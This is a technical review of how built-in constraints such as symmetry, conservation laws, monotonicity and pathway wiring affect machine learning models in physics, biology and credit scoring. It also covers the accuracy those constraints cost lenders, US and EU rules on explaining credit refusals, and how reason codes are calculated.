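The best-known evidence against built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that the network did not need equivariance, so they left it out to simplify the design and used random rotations during training instead. This shows that a leading system can do without the constraint. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than its predecessor on protein complexes, but the team had changed much else at the same time, so the result does not show that removing equivariance improved accuracy.

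Genesis Molecular AI, a drug discovery company, later put an equivariant component back into a similar system, Pearl. *Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) reports accurate and physically possible structures for 85.2% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, counting the best of five attempts by each system. But Pearl also learned from a large synthetic dataset and could use known structures of related molecules as templates. Its performance rose with the amount of synthetic data, so the comparison does not show how much the equivariant component contributed.

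Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, ran a more controlled test. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and found that the error *L* fell with training computation *C* according to

$$L(C) = F\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where *F* is a constant. A larger γ means that extra computation helps more.

| Network | Geometric information | γ | Reduction in error from 100 times more computation |
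|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no symmetry | 0.142 | 1.9-fold |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.173 | 2.2-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 3.2-fold |
| eSEN | More detailed descriptions of direction | 0.403 | 6.4-fold |

On these figures, the advantage of the constrained networks grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant advantage. Neither augmentation nor an extra training penalty for breaking the symmetry changed the exponent of the unconstrained network.

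However, γ is only 0.031 higher for the simplest equivariant network than for the network with no symmetry, while it differs by up to 0.230 among the three constrained networks. Most of the benefit may therefore come from richer geometric information rather than symmetry itself. The researchers also limited model size to what fitted on a single graphics processor and left out ordinary transformers because their training was unstable.

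Creed and colleagues still consider the question open. They note that equivariance often loses its efficiency advantage once researchers account for the extra parameters it adds. So a developer with plenty of data may reasonably choose either approach for accuracy, but has to build the symmetry in if it must hold exactly.

### Conservation laws in the output layer

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are too large to show individual clouds. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to estimate how rising air redistributes heat and water within each box. An unconstrained network can create or destroy a little water or energy at every step, and these errors can build up over a long simulation.

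Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, prevent this by adding fixed layers after the trained part of the network. The follow-up paper *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) writes the conservation laws as

$$C\begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix} = 0$$

where *x* contains 304 inputs, *y* contains 218 outputs, and the four rows of the matrix *C* express rules for mass, energy and radiation. The trained part predicts all but four of the outputs, and the fixed layers solve the four equations for the rest.

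In a simplified version, if the network predicts that the air loses 10 units of water vapour and clouds gain 3, the fixed layer sets rainfall to 7. One weakness is that errors can add up in the calculated output. If the true figures are 9 and 4, rainfall should be 5, so two errors of 1 produce an error of 2. But *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019) explains that training measures the error after the fixed layers, so the network also learns to make the calculated outputs accurate.

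Beucler and colleagues found that this method satisfied the laws to within the computer's rounding error and was no less accurate than an unconstrained network. It also reduced errors in the outputs that the constraints affected most. When they instead penalised violations during training, a heavier penalty brought the network closer to the laws but made its predictions less accurate.

The laws are exact, but they guarantee only that the budget balances. If the air loses 10 units of vapour but the network predicts 20, the fixed layer will calculate too much rain, and the water budget will still balance.

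### Selecting collisions at CERN

Physicists at CERN's LHCb experiment adopted a constrained network mainly for assurance. The experiment studies particles from proton collisions and produces about 4 terabytes of data per second, which software called a trigger must cut by a factor of about 400 before storage. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, stress that physicists can never recover a collision the trigger discards.

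The trigger looks for particles containing a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before they decay. A decay far from the collision point is therefore a promising sign, up to a certain distance. Few of these particles live long enough to go much further, so most apparent decays at extreme distances come from other particles hitting the detector. An unconstrained network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject the most distant decays (Kitouni, Nolte and Williams, 2021, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*).

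This was the best strategy on the simulated data, but it was not what the physicists wanted. They are especially interested in the longest-lived particles, and some theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live longer still. More training data could not solve the problem, since nobody can simulate every particle that might exist. The physicists also knew that the detector's calibration would drift, and they did not want small changes in its measurements to cause large changes in what the trigger kept.

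Kitouni and colleagues dealt with both problems in one design. They first build a network *g* whose output can change only so fast:

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le \lambda\,\lVert x - y \rVert_1$$

The right-hand side adds up the differences between two sets of inputs and multiplies the total by a chosen limit λ, called the Lipschitz constant. During training, the software scales down the weights so that the layers together cannot multiply a difference by more than λ. ReLU neurons work poorly under this limit because they set negative values to zero, so the researchers replaced them with an operation that sorts numbers.

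They then add a rising straight line for each input in the set *I* that should have a monotone effect:

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i$$

The slope of *g* in any one input lies between −λ and λ. For a monotone input, adding λ to the slope makes the range 0 to 2λ, so the score can never fall as that input rises. In the standard LHCb version, λ is 2, so a calibration error of 0.01 in a monotone input, on the scale the network uses, can change the score by at most 0.04. For any other input, the limit is 0.02. These limits also hold for collisions unlike any in the training data.

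The monotone models were slightly less efficient than the unconstrained network, meaning that the trigger kept a smaller share of the wanted decays. In a simplified version with two inputs, they lost "a few percent" of efficiency overall, but their efficiency was nearly uniform for particles that lived longer than a few trillionths of a second. The loss was also small in the standard version with four inputs, which the team tested on 41 types of decay. Kitouni and colleagues argue that the real loss is probably negligible, because they ran the test as if the simulation were perfect, which favoured the network that fitted it most closely. This is plausible, but a test on simulated data cannot confirm it.

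Boosted trees with monotonicity constraints also kept the distant decays, but their scores changed in jumps, which could complicate later measurements. The new network gave smooth scores and ran four times faster than the boosted trees that LHCb had planned to use. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), a later paper by the same team, LHCb then used the design for real-time selection.

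Delaney and colleagues adapted the monotone network for a later stage of the trigger, with four monotone inputs out of nine. They tested it on a type of decay left out of training. It kept more of the very distant decays than an unconstrained network of the same size did, and about as many of the others. Even so, its efficiency dropped at the greatest distances. The guarantee applies to two decays that differ only in a monotone input, but real decays at great distances also differ in their unconstrained inputs, which can look more like background.

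### Networks wired like a cell

The constraints at LHCb, like symmetry and conservation laws, limit the output but don't make the trained computation readable, although the arithmetic in the conservation layers is simple enough to follow. Some biologists have tried to make the inside of a network readable by naming its neurons before training.

They take the names and connections from databases of biological knowledge. The first layer might represent genes, the next specific processes such as repairing one kind of DNA damage, and later layers broader processes. In *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, training can adjust the weight between process *i* and process *j* only if the database lists *i* as part of *j*. Otherwise the weight stays at zero.

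DCell, an early example, predicts how deleting genes affects the growth of yeast. Its connections follow the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of cell parts and processes. The review *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* reports that DCell performs about as well as an unconstrained network. It also describes a network based on the Gene Ontology that predicted protein functions worse than one that did not use it.

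P-NET uses 3,007 biological pathways (groups of genes and proteins that work together) to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues trained and tested it on data from 1,013 tumours and reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021). P-NET had a higher average AUC than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters at every training set size, and the difference was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 samples.

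The researchers also used P-NET to look for genes involved in the disease. MDM4, whose role in resistance to treatment was poorly understood, ranked highly. When they disabled the gene in prostate cancer cells, the cells multiplied more slowly. This is evidence from outside the network that MDM4 matters, but it does not show that the biological wiring was necessary to find it.

A network that follows biological pathways has far fewer connections than a fully connected one, and this sparsity alone could improve its accuracy when data are scarce. To separate the effect of sparsity from that of the biology, *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 published pathway models with equally sparse versions whose links were random. The random versions performed significantly better in three cases and showed no significant difference in the other twelve. For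 five of the models, the researchers repeated the randomisation 30 times to check that they had not chosen an unusually good random network.

The random versions also found many of the same disease genes. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 highest-ranked inputs were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 in its random version. When a pathway network identifies a familiar gene, it is therefore hard to credit the wiring, because the data may contain a signal strong enough for almost any network to find.

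The rankings can also change from one training run to the next. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times with different starting weights. Its accuracy and the importance of many neurons stayed about the same, but the importance of other neurons changed considerably. In two layers, the most important neuron in the published network usually ranked second in the retrained networks.

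They then trained P-NET on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so that it could learn nothing real about cancer. Some neurons still received high importance scores, and they were the same ones on each run. These tended to be neurons that many others could reach through the wiring. TP53, a well-known cancer gene, scored no higher than this effect alone would produce. MDM4 scored higher than the shuffled control, which supports the original finding.

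Comparing each score with its control made the rankings more specific to each type of cancer. The correlations between the rankings for four types ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before this correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. A user of such a network should therefore ask for results from repeated training, shuffled diagnoses and random wiring before treating an important neuron as a biological finding.

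A model that predicts poorly can still produce useful rankings. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) gave P-NET only inherited mutations, which are so rare that patients in the data averaged less than one harmful mutation each. P-NET predicted worse than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. But with one set of these mutations, its top-ranked gene was BRCA2, which was already linked to the spread of prostate cancer.

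Conservation laws apply to every parcel of air, but pathway databases cover only some genes and do not show how pathways change during disease. If a link is missing from the database, the network cannot learn that connection. The names are also less reliable than they look, because a neuron called "DNA repair" receives signals from the right genes but can learn to calculate anything those signals allow. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that such neurons may mix several unrelated signals. The wiring shows only where a neuron's information comes from, so researchers still have to test what the neuron does with it.

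### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression avoids hidden neurons by searching for a formula that a person can read. The user chooses the variables and the permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and square roots. A program generates many formulas, keeps the best, changes or combines them and repeats the process. A typical score to minimise is

$$\sum_{i}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{length}(f)$$

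where the first part measures the error and λ sets how strongly the search favours short formulas.

Kepler's third law is an example. Suppose the program receives the distances *a* of the six innermost planets from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1, and their orbital periods *T* in years. The formula *T* = *a* is short but gives Saturn a period of 9.5 years instead of the actual 29.5, and *T* = *a*² gives 91 years. The slightly longer *T* = *a*√*a* gives 29.5 years and fits the other five planets almost exactly.

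The formula also correctly predicts a period of 84 years for Uranus, which is about 19.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Boosted trees could fit the same six planets just as well, but their predictions stay flat beyond the last split, so they would give Uranus about the same period as Saturn. This example favours symbolic regression because the true law is short. If the real relationship has no short formula, the search will produce formulas that are either less accurate or too long to understand.

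Of the constraints described here, only a short formula makes the whole calculation readable. But the search could find Kepler's law only because someone had already turned observations of moving lights into distances and periods. *From Observation to Insight* makes a similar point about methods that search for causes among a fixed list of variables, since finding the right variables is often a central part of the discovery. The source of the numbers also matters, since a formula fitted to a network's predictions, as in Vafa and colleagues' orbit study, can be readable but physically meaningless.

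## What the constraints cost in lending accuracy

The monotone network at LHCb missed a few of the decays that an unconstrained network would have kept. A lender who adds monotonicity constraints may likewise rank some borrowers less accurately, and so refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who default.

How much accuracy a lender loses by using a constrained model depends on what it would use otherwise. A constrained model is usually slightly less accurate than the same kind of model without constraints, but many lenders have never used an unconstrained machine learning model. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, note that the linear model is still the closest thing to an industry standard. The usual example is logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. A lender that uses a linear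 model may gain accuracy by switching to a constrained machine learning model.

### The price of monotonicity

Koklev measured what boosted trees lose when a developer adds constraints. For each of five public datasets, Koklev trained constrained and unconstrained models with three boosting libraries: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both versions learned from the same records, faced the same test records and chose from the same grid of settings. The price of monotonicity is the relative loss in performance:

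$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{unconstrained}}} \times 100\%$$

If constraints lower the AUC from 0.800 to 0.792, the relative loss is 1%. This figure slightly understates the loss, because random guessing already scores 0.5. The same fall removes 2.7% of the model's advantage over guessing. A negative loss means that the constraints raised the AUC.

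| Dataset | Records | Variables constrained | Price in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (personal loans) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer credit) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% |
| German Credit (consumer credit) | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% |

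The ranges cover the three libraries. The library mattered less than the dataset. The average loss in accuracy was 0.6% for CatBoost and 0.9% for the other two.

To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev redrew the test records at random 1,000 times and scored both models on the same records each time. Luck in the draw then affects both models, which makes small differences easier to detect. With 225,277 test loans from Lending Club, even an accuracy loss of 0.1% was distinguishable from zero for two of the libraries. German Credit had only 300 test records, and XGBoost's result there could have been anywhere from a 1.0% gain to a 3.2% loss.

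Koklev split each dataset only once, so redrawing the test records does not show how much the results depend on which records were used for training. Another split might noticeably change the smaller accuracy losses. The Lending Club result is the most realistic because Koklev trained the models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, and lenders also have to use past loans to predict how later ones will turn out.

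### A larger loss among bankrupt companies

The constraints worsened performance on Polish Bankruptcy by 2 to 3% on one measure, but by more on two others. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the model's precision averaged over all levels of recall, fell by 13.6 to 16.4%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for bankruptcy, 0 for survival), got worse by about 13%.

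AUC can hide such a loss when defaults are rare. Suppose that 47 of 1,000 companies go bankrupt, close to the 4.7% in the Polish data, and that a perfect model ranks all 47 as the riskiest. If another model ranks ten healthy companies above them, each bankrupt company still outranks 943 of the 953 healthy ones, so the AUC falls by only 1%. But a bank that reviewed the ten companies ranked riskiest would find only healthy ones, and the area under the precision-recall curve falls by 36%.

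The higher Brier score is harder to interpret. Koklev treats it as a measure of calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual rates. But the score also gets worse when a model separates safe companies from risky ones less sharply, even if its probabilities are right on average. Lenders use the probabilities to set interest rates and reserves, so it would be useful to know how much of the 13% comes from worse calibration.

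Koklev suggests that the constraints hurt accuracy on Polish Bankruptcy because there were many of them for a fairly small dataset. The share of variables constrained cannot alone explain the loss, since Koklev constrained a similar share in Give Me Some Credit and lost almost no accuracy. But Polish Bankruptcy also has the most variables and the lowest default rate of the five datasets, and it is the only one about companies. Five datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

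The constraints may also be less accurate for companies than for people. An extra missed payment is bad news about almost any borrower. A high ratio of current assets to short-term debt usually indicates a healthy company, but a company can also have a high ratio because nobody will lend to it any more. There is little reason to expect the constraints to reduce a consumer lender's accuracy as much as they did on the Polish data.

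### Constraints in the wrong direction

Koklev also reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the predicted risk. For XGBoost, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. The loss was 21.2% on Give Me Some Credit, 9.7% on Lending Club, 5.6% on Taiwan Credit and 2.5% on German Credit, where it was not statistically significant.

Koklev takes this as evidence that the original directions were right, but it is only evidence that they were right on the whole. If risk rises with missed payments and the constraint only allows predicted risk to fall, the best-fitting model more or less ignores missed payments. The test therefore mostly measures how much information the constrained variables carry. Reversing the constraint would also reduce accuracy for a variable whose effect rises over most of its range and then falls, even though the original constraint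 is partly wrong.

On Polish Bankruptcy, reversing the constraints increased the accuracy loss to only 1.6 times its original level. Koklev concludes that constraints in either direction considerably reduce accuracy on this dataset. Koklev also advises lenders to reconsider their constraints if they reduce accuracy about as much as reversed ones would, and the Polish constraints come closest to that.

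A lender could use the same test to catch a constraint entered in the wrong direction. The test would work poorly in cases like the asthma effect, where the records are misleading. A constraint that stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk of death would make predictions on those hospital records worse, so it would fail the test.

### Which borrowers gain and lose

The average loss of accuracy can hide large changes in individual borrowers' predicted risk. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues (2025) compared XGBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints on Lending Club data and examined how each borrower's predicted risk changed. The constraints pulled predictions towards the average, raising low risks and lowering high ones. One possible reason is that the software caps leaf values at each constrained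 split, which makes extreme predictions harder to reach.

In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso report that borrowers whose predicted risk rose from a low level were often younger people with higher incomes. They describe the loss of accuracy as a difference "in the second decimal" but don't name the measure. If they mean AUC, the loss is probably several times larger than the 0.1% Koklev found on Lending Club, which would change only the third decimal. The two studies may have constrained different variables, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

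Alonso-Robisco and colleagues found that predicted risk fell more for people who went on to default than for people who repaid, and they think this explains the loss of accuracy. It may not explain a loss in AUC, which falls only if the ranking of borrowers by risk changes. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% and the constraints halve every borrower's distance from it. A defaulter at 40% drops to 30%, and someone at 24% who repays drops to 22%. The defaulter's predicted risk has fallen much further, but the ranking of all borrowers is the same, so AUC is too.

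The researchers conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit, but that depends on how the lender uses the predictions. If it approves a fixed share of applicants, pulling all predictions evenly towards the average doesn't change who is approved, because the ranking stays the same. If it refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, an applicant who moves from 9% to 11% loses the loan, while one who moves from 40% to 30% is still refused. A strict lender that kept its old cutoff would approve fewer people. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk might also charge its safest borrowers more.

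Replacing a traditional model with a more flexible one also redistributes credit. According to the Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, a summary of research on American borrowers, a more sophisticated algorithm lowered the predicted risk of about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The researchers attribute most of this difference to the algorithm's flexibility rather than to its ability to infer a borrower's race. Giving up some flexibility may therefore affect these groups differently, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of monotonicity constraints.

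### Constrained models against older ones

Intuit, an American company that sells accounting software and lends to small businesses, has tested both comparisons on its own loans. In *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring* (2020), Wang, Lesner and colleagues compared a scorecard with XGBoost under monotonicity constraints. They used the K-S statistic, which is the largest gap at any cutoff between the share of bad loans rejected and the share of good loans rejected. A cutoff that rejects 65% of bad loans and 21% of good ones has a gap of 0.44.

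The constrained model scored 0.437, about 7% higher than the scorecard's 0.410. If both models rejected the same share of good loans at their best cutoffs, the constrained model would catch nearly three more of every 100 bad loans. The researchers had adjusted the scorecard's bins by hand to make it monotone too, so the gain came from XGBoost's flexibility in other respects. Logistic regression scored only 0.335.

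Wang and colleagues then removed the constraints from XGBoost, and it performed worse. In repeated cross-validation, the constrained version had a K-S statistic about 8% higher and an AUC about 3% higher. If the same difference applied to the main test, unconstrained XGBoost would have had a K-S of about 0.405, slightly below the scorecard's.

This result is some evidence against Koklev's suggestion that many constraints reduce accuracy when data are limited. Intuit's data were limited, with hundreds of variables and tens of thousands of loans, of which little more than a quarter had matured. Wang and colleagues suspect that the constraints kept the model from fitting noise. The variables were noisy because they came from bank transactions that software had categorized with about 80% accuracy. Better-tuned settings might have achieved some of the same benefit without constraints.

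Chen and Ye made both comparisons for their monotone additive networks, and *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports them for a model of about 10,000 home-equity applications released by FICO. That model sorts 23 variables into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. An additive model with monotonicity constraints turns each group into a separate risk estimate, and the final prediction combines the ten estimates. The table gives the AUCs. The unconstrained model is a fully connected network in the first two rows and XGBoost in the others.

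| Dataset | Logistic regression | Unconstrained model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit | 0.736 | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| FICO home equity, original inputs | 0.771 | 0.782 | – |
| FICO home equity, binned inputs | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.806 |

The constrained models match or slightly beat the unconstrained ones in every case. On Chen and Ye's datasets, neither additivity nor monotonicity measurably reduced accuracy. However, their unconstrained network had a single hidden layer of just two neurons. They found this was enough for their data, but it is a poor proxy for the black boxes a lender might consider.

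Monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy only slightly compared with other choices that lenders make. Chen and Ye left age out of their Give Me Some Credit models to avoid discrimination, which lowered the AUC of the unconstrained network from 0.811 to 0.800, or about 1.4%. Koklev's monotonicity constraints lowered AUC by at most 0.2% on the same dataset, about a seventh as much.

The FICO results suggest that part of the apparent advantage over older models comes from giving those models poor inputs. Logistic regression scored 0.771 on the original variables, but 0.801, nearly matching the other models, once the researchers had divided each variable into bins, as scorecards do. In Chen and Ye's Taiwanese data, a linear model has to treat the step from "paid in full" to "carried a balance" like the step from three to four months late. A proper scorecard would avoid this problem, so the gap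 of more than five points in the first row probably overstates what a lender already using one would gain by switching.

Binning also raised XGBoost's AUC, from 0.782 to 0.800. This is surprising, since trees choose their own cutoffs. XGBoost may have overfitted the original variables, and binning would have limited that by leaving fewer cutoffs to choose from.

Stricter forms of readability can reduce performance more. A rival model built from a few yes-or-no rules had an AUC of only 0.621 on the FICO data. That looks too low for a model that was right 71.1% of the time, because the two numbers should be close when about half of the applicants defaulted. But even an AUC of 0.71 would be well below the others, because a model that only answers yes or no cannot rank applicants who get the same answer.

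### From AUC to loans

Lenders care about defaults and refusals, but Koklev leaves it to future research to convert the accuracy lost to monotonicity constraints into capital or profit. A fall in AUC from 0.800 to 0.792 means that, for every 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the model ranks eight more in the wrong order. The number of extra defaults depends on where those pairs fall relative to the approval cutoff. If both borrowers are far safer than the cutoff, the lender approves both anyway, and the mistake causes no extra defaults.

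Chen and Ye's Taiwanese test set had 7,500 customers, of whom 1,623 defaulted. Logistic regression flagged 368 of the defaulters and wrongly flagged 140 customers who paid. The additive network without constraints flagged 580 defaulters and 262 customers who paid, so it caught 212 more defaulters but raised 122 more false alarms. Adding the monotonicity constraints reduced total mistakes by roughly 15.

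These totals count both kinds of mistake equally, but a lender would be unlikely to, because one default usually loses more money than one repaid loan earns. The lender would have to choose a cutoff that reflects its own costs and count the mistakes again.

In Wang and colleagues' data, 8.5% of loans went bad. Rejecting the riskiest 20% according to the constrained model would have cut this rate to 4.9% among the remaining loans. Out of 1,000 loans, the lender would avoid about 46 of the 85 bad ones and turn away about 154 customers who would have repaid. These figures show the benefit of using the constrained model to screen loans that Intuit had already approved. Wang and colleagues report the effect of the constraints themselves only in terms of the K-S statistic and AUC.

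### Borrowers who never got a loan

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Lending Club's records cover loans that investors funded, and the FICO data cover a group already screened by an undisclosed rule. The accuracy lost to monotonicity is therefore unknown for applicants a lender would normally refuse, even though a new model might accept some of them.

Chen and Ye argue that constraints should help more with such people than the tests suggest. In their Taiwanese data, the drop in defaults among customers four months late may exist only because the riskiest customers are missing. If so, an unconstrained model that learns the drop is making a mistake, but the mistake improves its test score because the test records come from the same selected group. A constrained model would avoid the mistake, but its test score would not show the benefit. This is a good reason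 to suspect that the tests sometimes overstate the accuracy lost to constraints.

Lenders try to fill the gap with reject inference, which *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (the 2024 guide) describes as adding data from rejected applications to the model. But nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to estimate those outcomes, and estimates can't establish which of two models is more accurate. Lending to a random sample of people the lender would otherwise refuse would be a much better test, though it would lead to some extra defaults.

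The public datasets also have fewer variables than many lenders use. Lending Club has eight in Koklev's version and Give Me Some Credit has ten, while a lender may have hundreds. Intuit's result suggests that constraints can reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it, with hundreds of variables, but it comes from one company and one kind of loan.

### Tabular foundation models in 2026

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate alternative to a constrained model. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, including German Credit and Give Me Some Credit. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without tuning. Their lead was largest when there were few records or defaults were rare.

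The researchers checked whether any of the models had seen the test data during pretraining. Most had trained only on synthetic tables, so they could not have. Two had trained on real tables, but their training data overlapped little with the benchmark, and they performed much worse than the leading models. Dataset size is also less of an obstacle than it was, since TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 can handle a million rows, compared with about 10,000 for TabPFN v2.

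This has probably widened the gap between the most accurate model and the most accurate model with a monotonicity guarantee. The usual methods enforce monotonicity while a model trains on the lender's own data, by rejecting splits or penalising slopes that violate it. A tabular foundation model skips that training and uses the same weights for every table, so a lender cannot simply build in a rule for the column that records missed payments.

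The size of the new gap is uncertain, because Baesens and colleagues studied accuracy, small samples and rare defaults rather than the effect of constraints. Measuring it would require repeating Koklev's comparison with TabPFN-3 in place of the unconstrained trees. The gap may be small for a large consumer lender, since the foundation models' advantage shrinks with more data. It could be larger for a bank with a few thousand company loans and few defaults. Such a portfolio resembles Polish Bankruptcy, where the constraints already reduced accuracy substantially, and foundation models gain the most on portfolios of this kind.

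## What assurance lenders gain and what they do not

A lender that accepts a small loss of accuracy for a monotonicity constraint gets a guarantee that an applicant's score cannot get worse if one constrained variable improves and the others stay the same. The guarantee is most useful when the lender refuses someone, because it then has to give reasons.

### What lenders have to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the rules under the first Act. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, explain that a lender does not have to describe how its model works, or even say whether an applicant's value on a variable was too high or too low.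 The rules discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. They do not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers the credit score itself. *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* (Turner and McBurnett, 2019) quotes the Act's rule that a person must receive up to four "key factors", the elements that lowered their score, in order of their effect on it. Lenders usually express these factors as reason codes, standard statements such as "too many recent inquiries". The reasons for a refusal can differ from the key factors, because a lender may also have rules outside the model, such as never lending to anyone with a bankruptcy on record.

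The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that on 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars that had given lenders guidance on complex models. The first, from 2022, told lenders to validate any method that explains a model by approximating it. The second warned them not to pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms unless those were the actual reasons, according to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a summary by a trade group for community banks. Lenders must still give reasons, because the two Acts require it, but they now have less official advice on whether a given explanation is good enough.

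Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show refused customers all the data the AI used and let them correct mistakes.

Bank supervisors want evidence that the model is sound, which is different from explaining one refusal. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to have independent experts examine a model's design, compare its predictions with real outcomes and monitor it while it is in use. If the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the experts can use "interpretability measures" or compare it with other models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion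 in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

The OCC's notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Blattner and Spiess cite that guidance for the expectation that each variable should have an understandable relationship to creditworthiness. A monotonicity constraint is one of the most direct ways to meet that expectation, but the guidance is no longer in force.

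European law gives applicants a broader right to an explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. The EU's AI Act also classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The main duties on such systems were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

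### Calculating reason codes

The standard way to produce reason codes is a method called points below maximum. For each variable, the lender calculates how much the score would rise if that variable had its best possible value and everything else stayed the same:

$$\text{points lost}_i = f(x_i^{*},\, r) - f(x_i,\, r)$$

Here *f* is the score, *x*ᵢ is the applicant's value, *x*ᵢ* is the best value and *r* stands for the other variables. The variables that lose the applicant the most points become the reason codes.

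Suppose a simple additive model has a maximum score of 850 and uses three variables:

| Variable | Applicant's value | Best value | Effect on score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −30 for each | 60 |
| Share of card limit used | 50% | 0% | −0.8 per percentage point | 40 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 years | 20 years | +3 per year | 30 |

The applicant loses 130 points and scores 720. The reasons, in order, are missed payments, card use and a short credit history.

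The best values are obvious in this model but may not be in an unconstrained one. The best share of the card limit might be 10% for one applicant and 60% for another, depending on their other variables, so the lender would have to search for it for each applicant. The best number of missed payments might even be three. With a monotonicity constraint, the best value is always at the same end of the variable's range. If the score can never rise with missed payments, zero is the best value for everyone, whatever *r* is. No variable can then have negative points lost, and no reason code can imply that an applicant should miss more payments.

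A monotonicity constraint doesn't settle the order of the reasons when variables interact. Suppose a second model also deducts 0.1 points for each percentage point of card use multiplied by each year that the oldest account falls short of 20. This costs the applicant another 0.1 × 50 × 10 = 50 points and lowers the score to 670. The model is still monotone in all three variables, but different ways of dividing up the 180 lost points give different answers:

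| Method | Missed payments | Card use | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one of the applicant's values | 60 | 90 | 80 | 230 |
| Worsen one value of a perfect application | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 |
| Average over every order of changes (Shapley values) | 60 | 65 | 55 | 180 |

The first row, points below maximum, counts the 50-point interaction twice because improving either card use or account age would remove it. The second row leaves the interaction out, and the third splits it equally. Each row ranks the three variables in a different order. All three methods are defensible, so a legal duty to list factors by their effect on the score does not determine a single list. In the additive model, the three methods agree.

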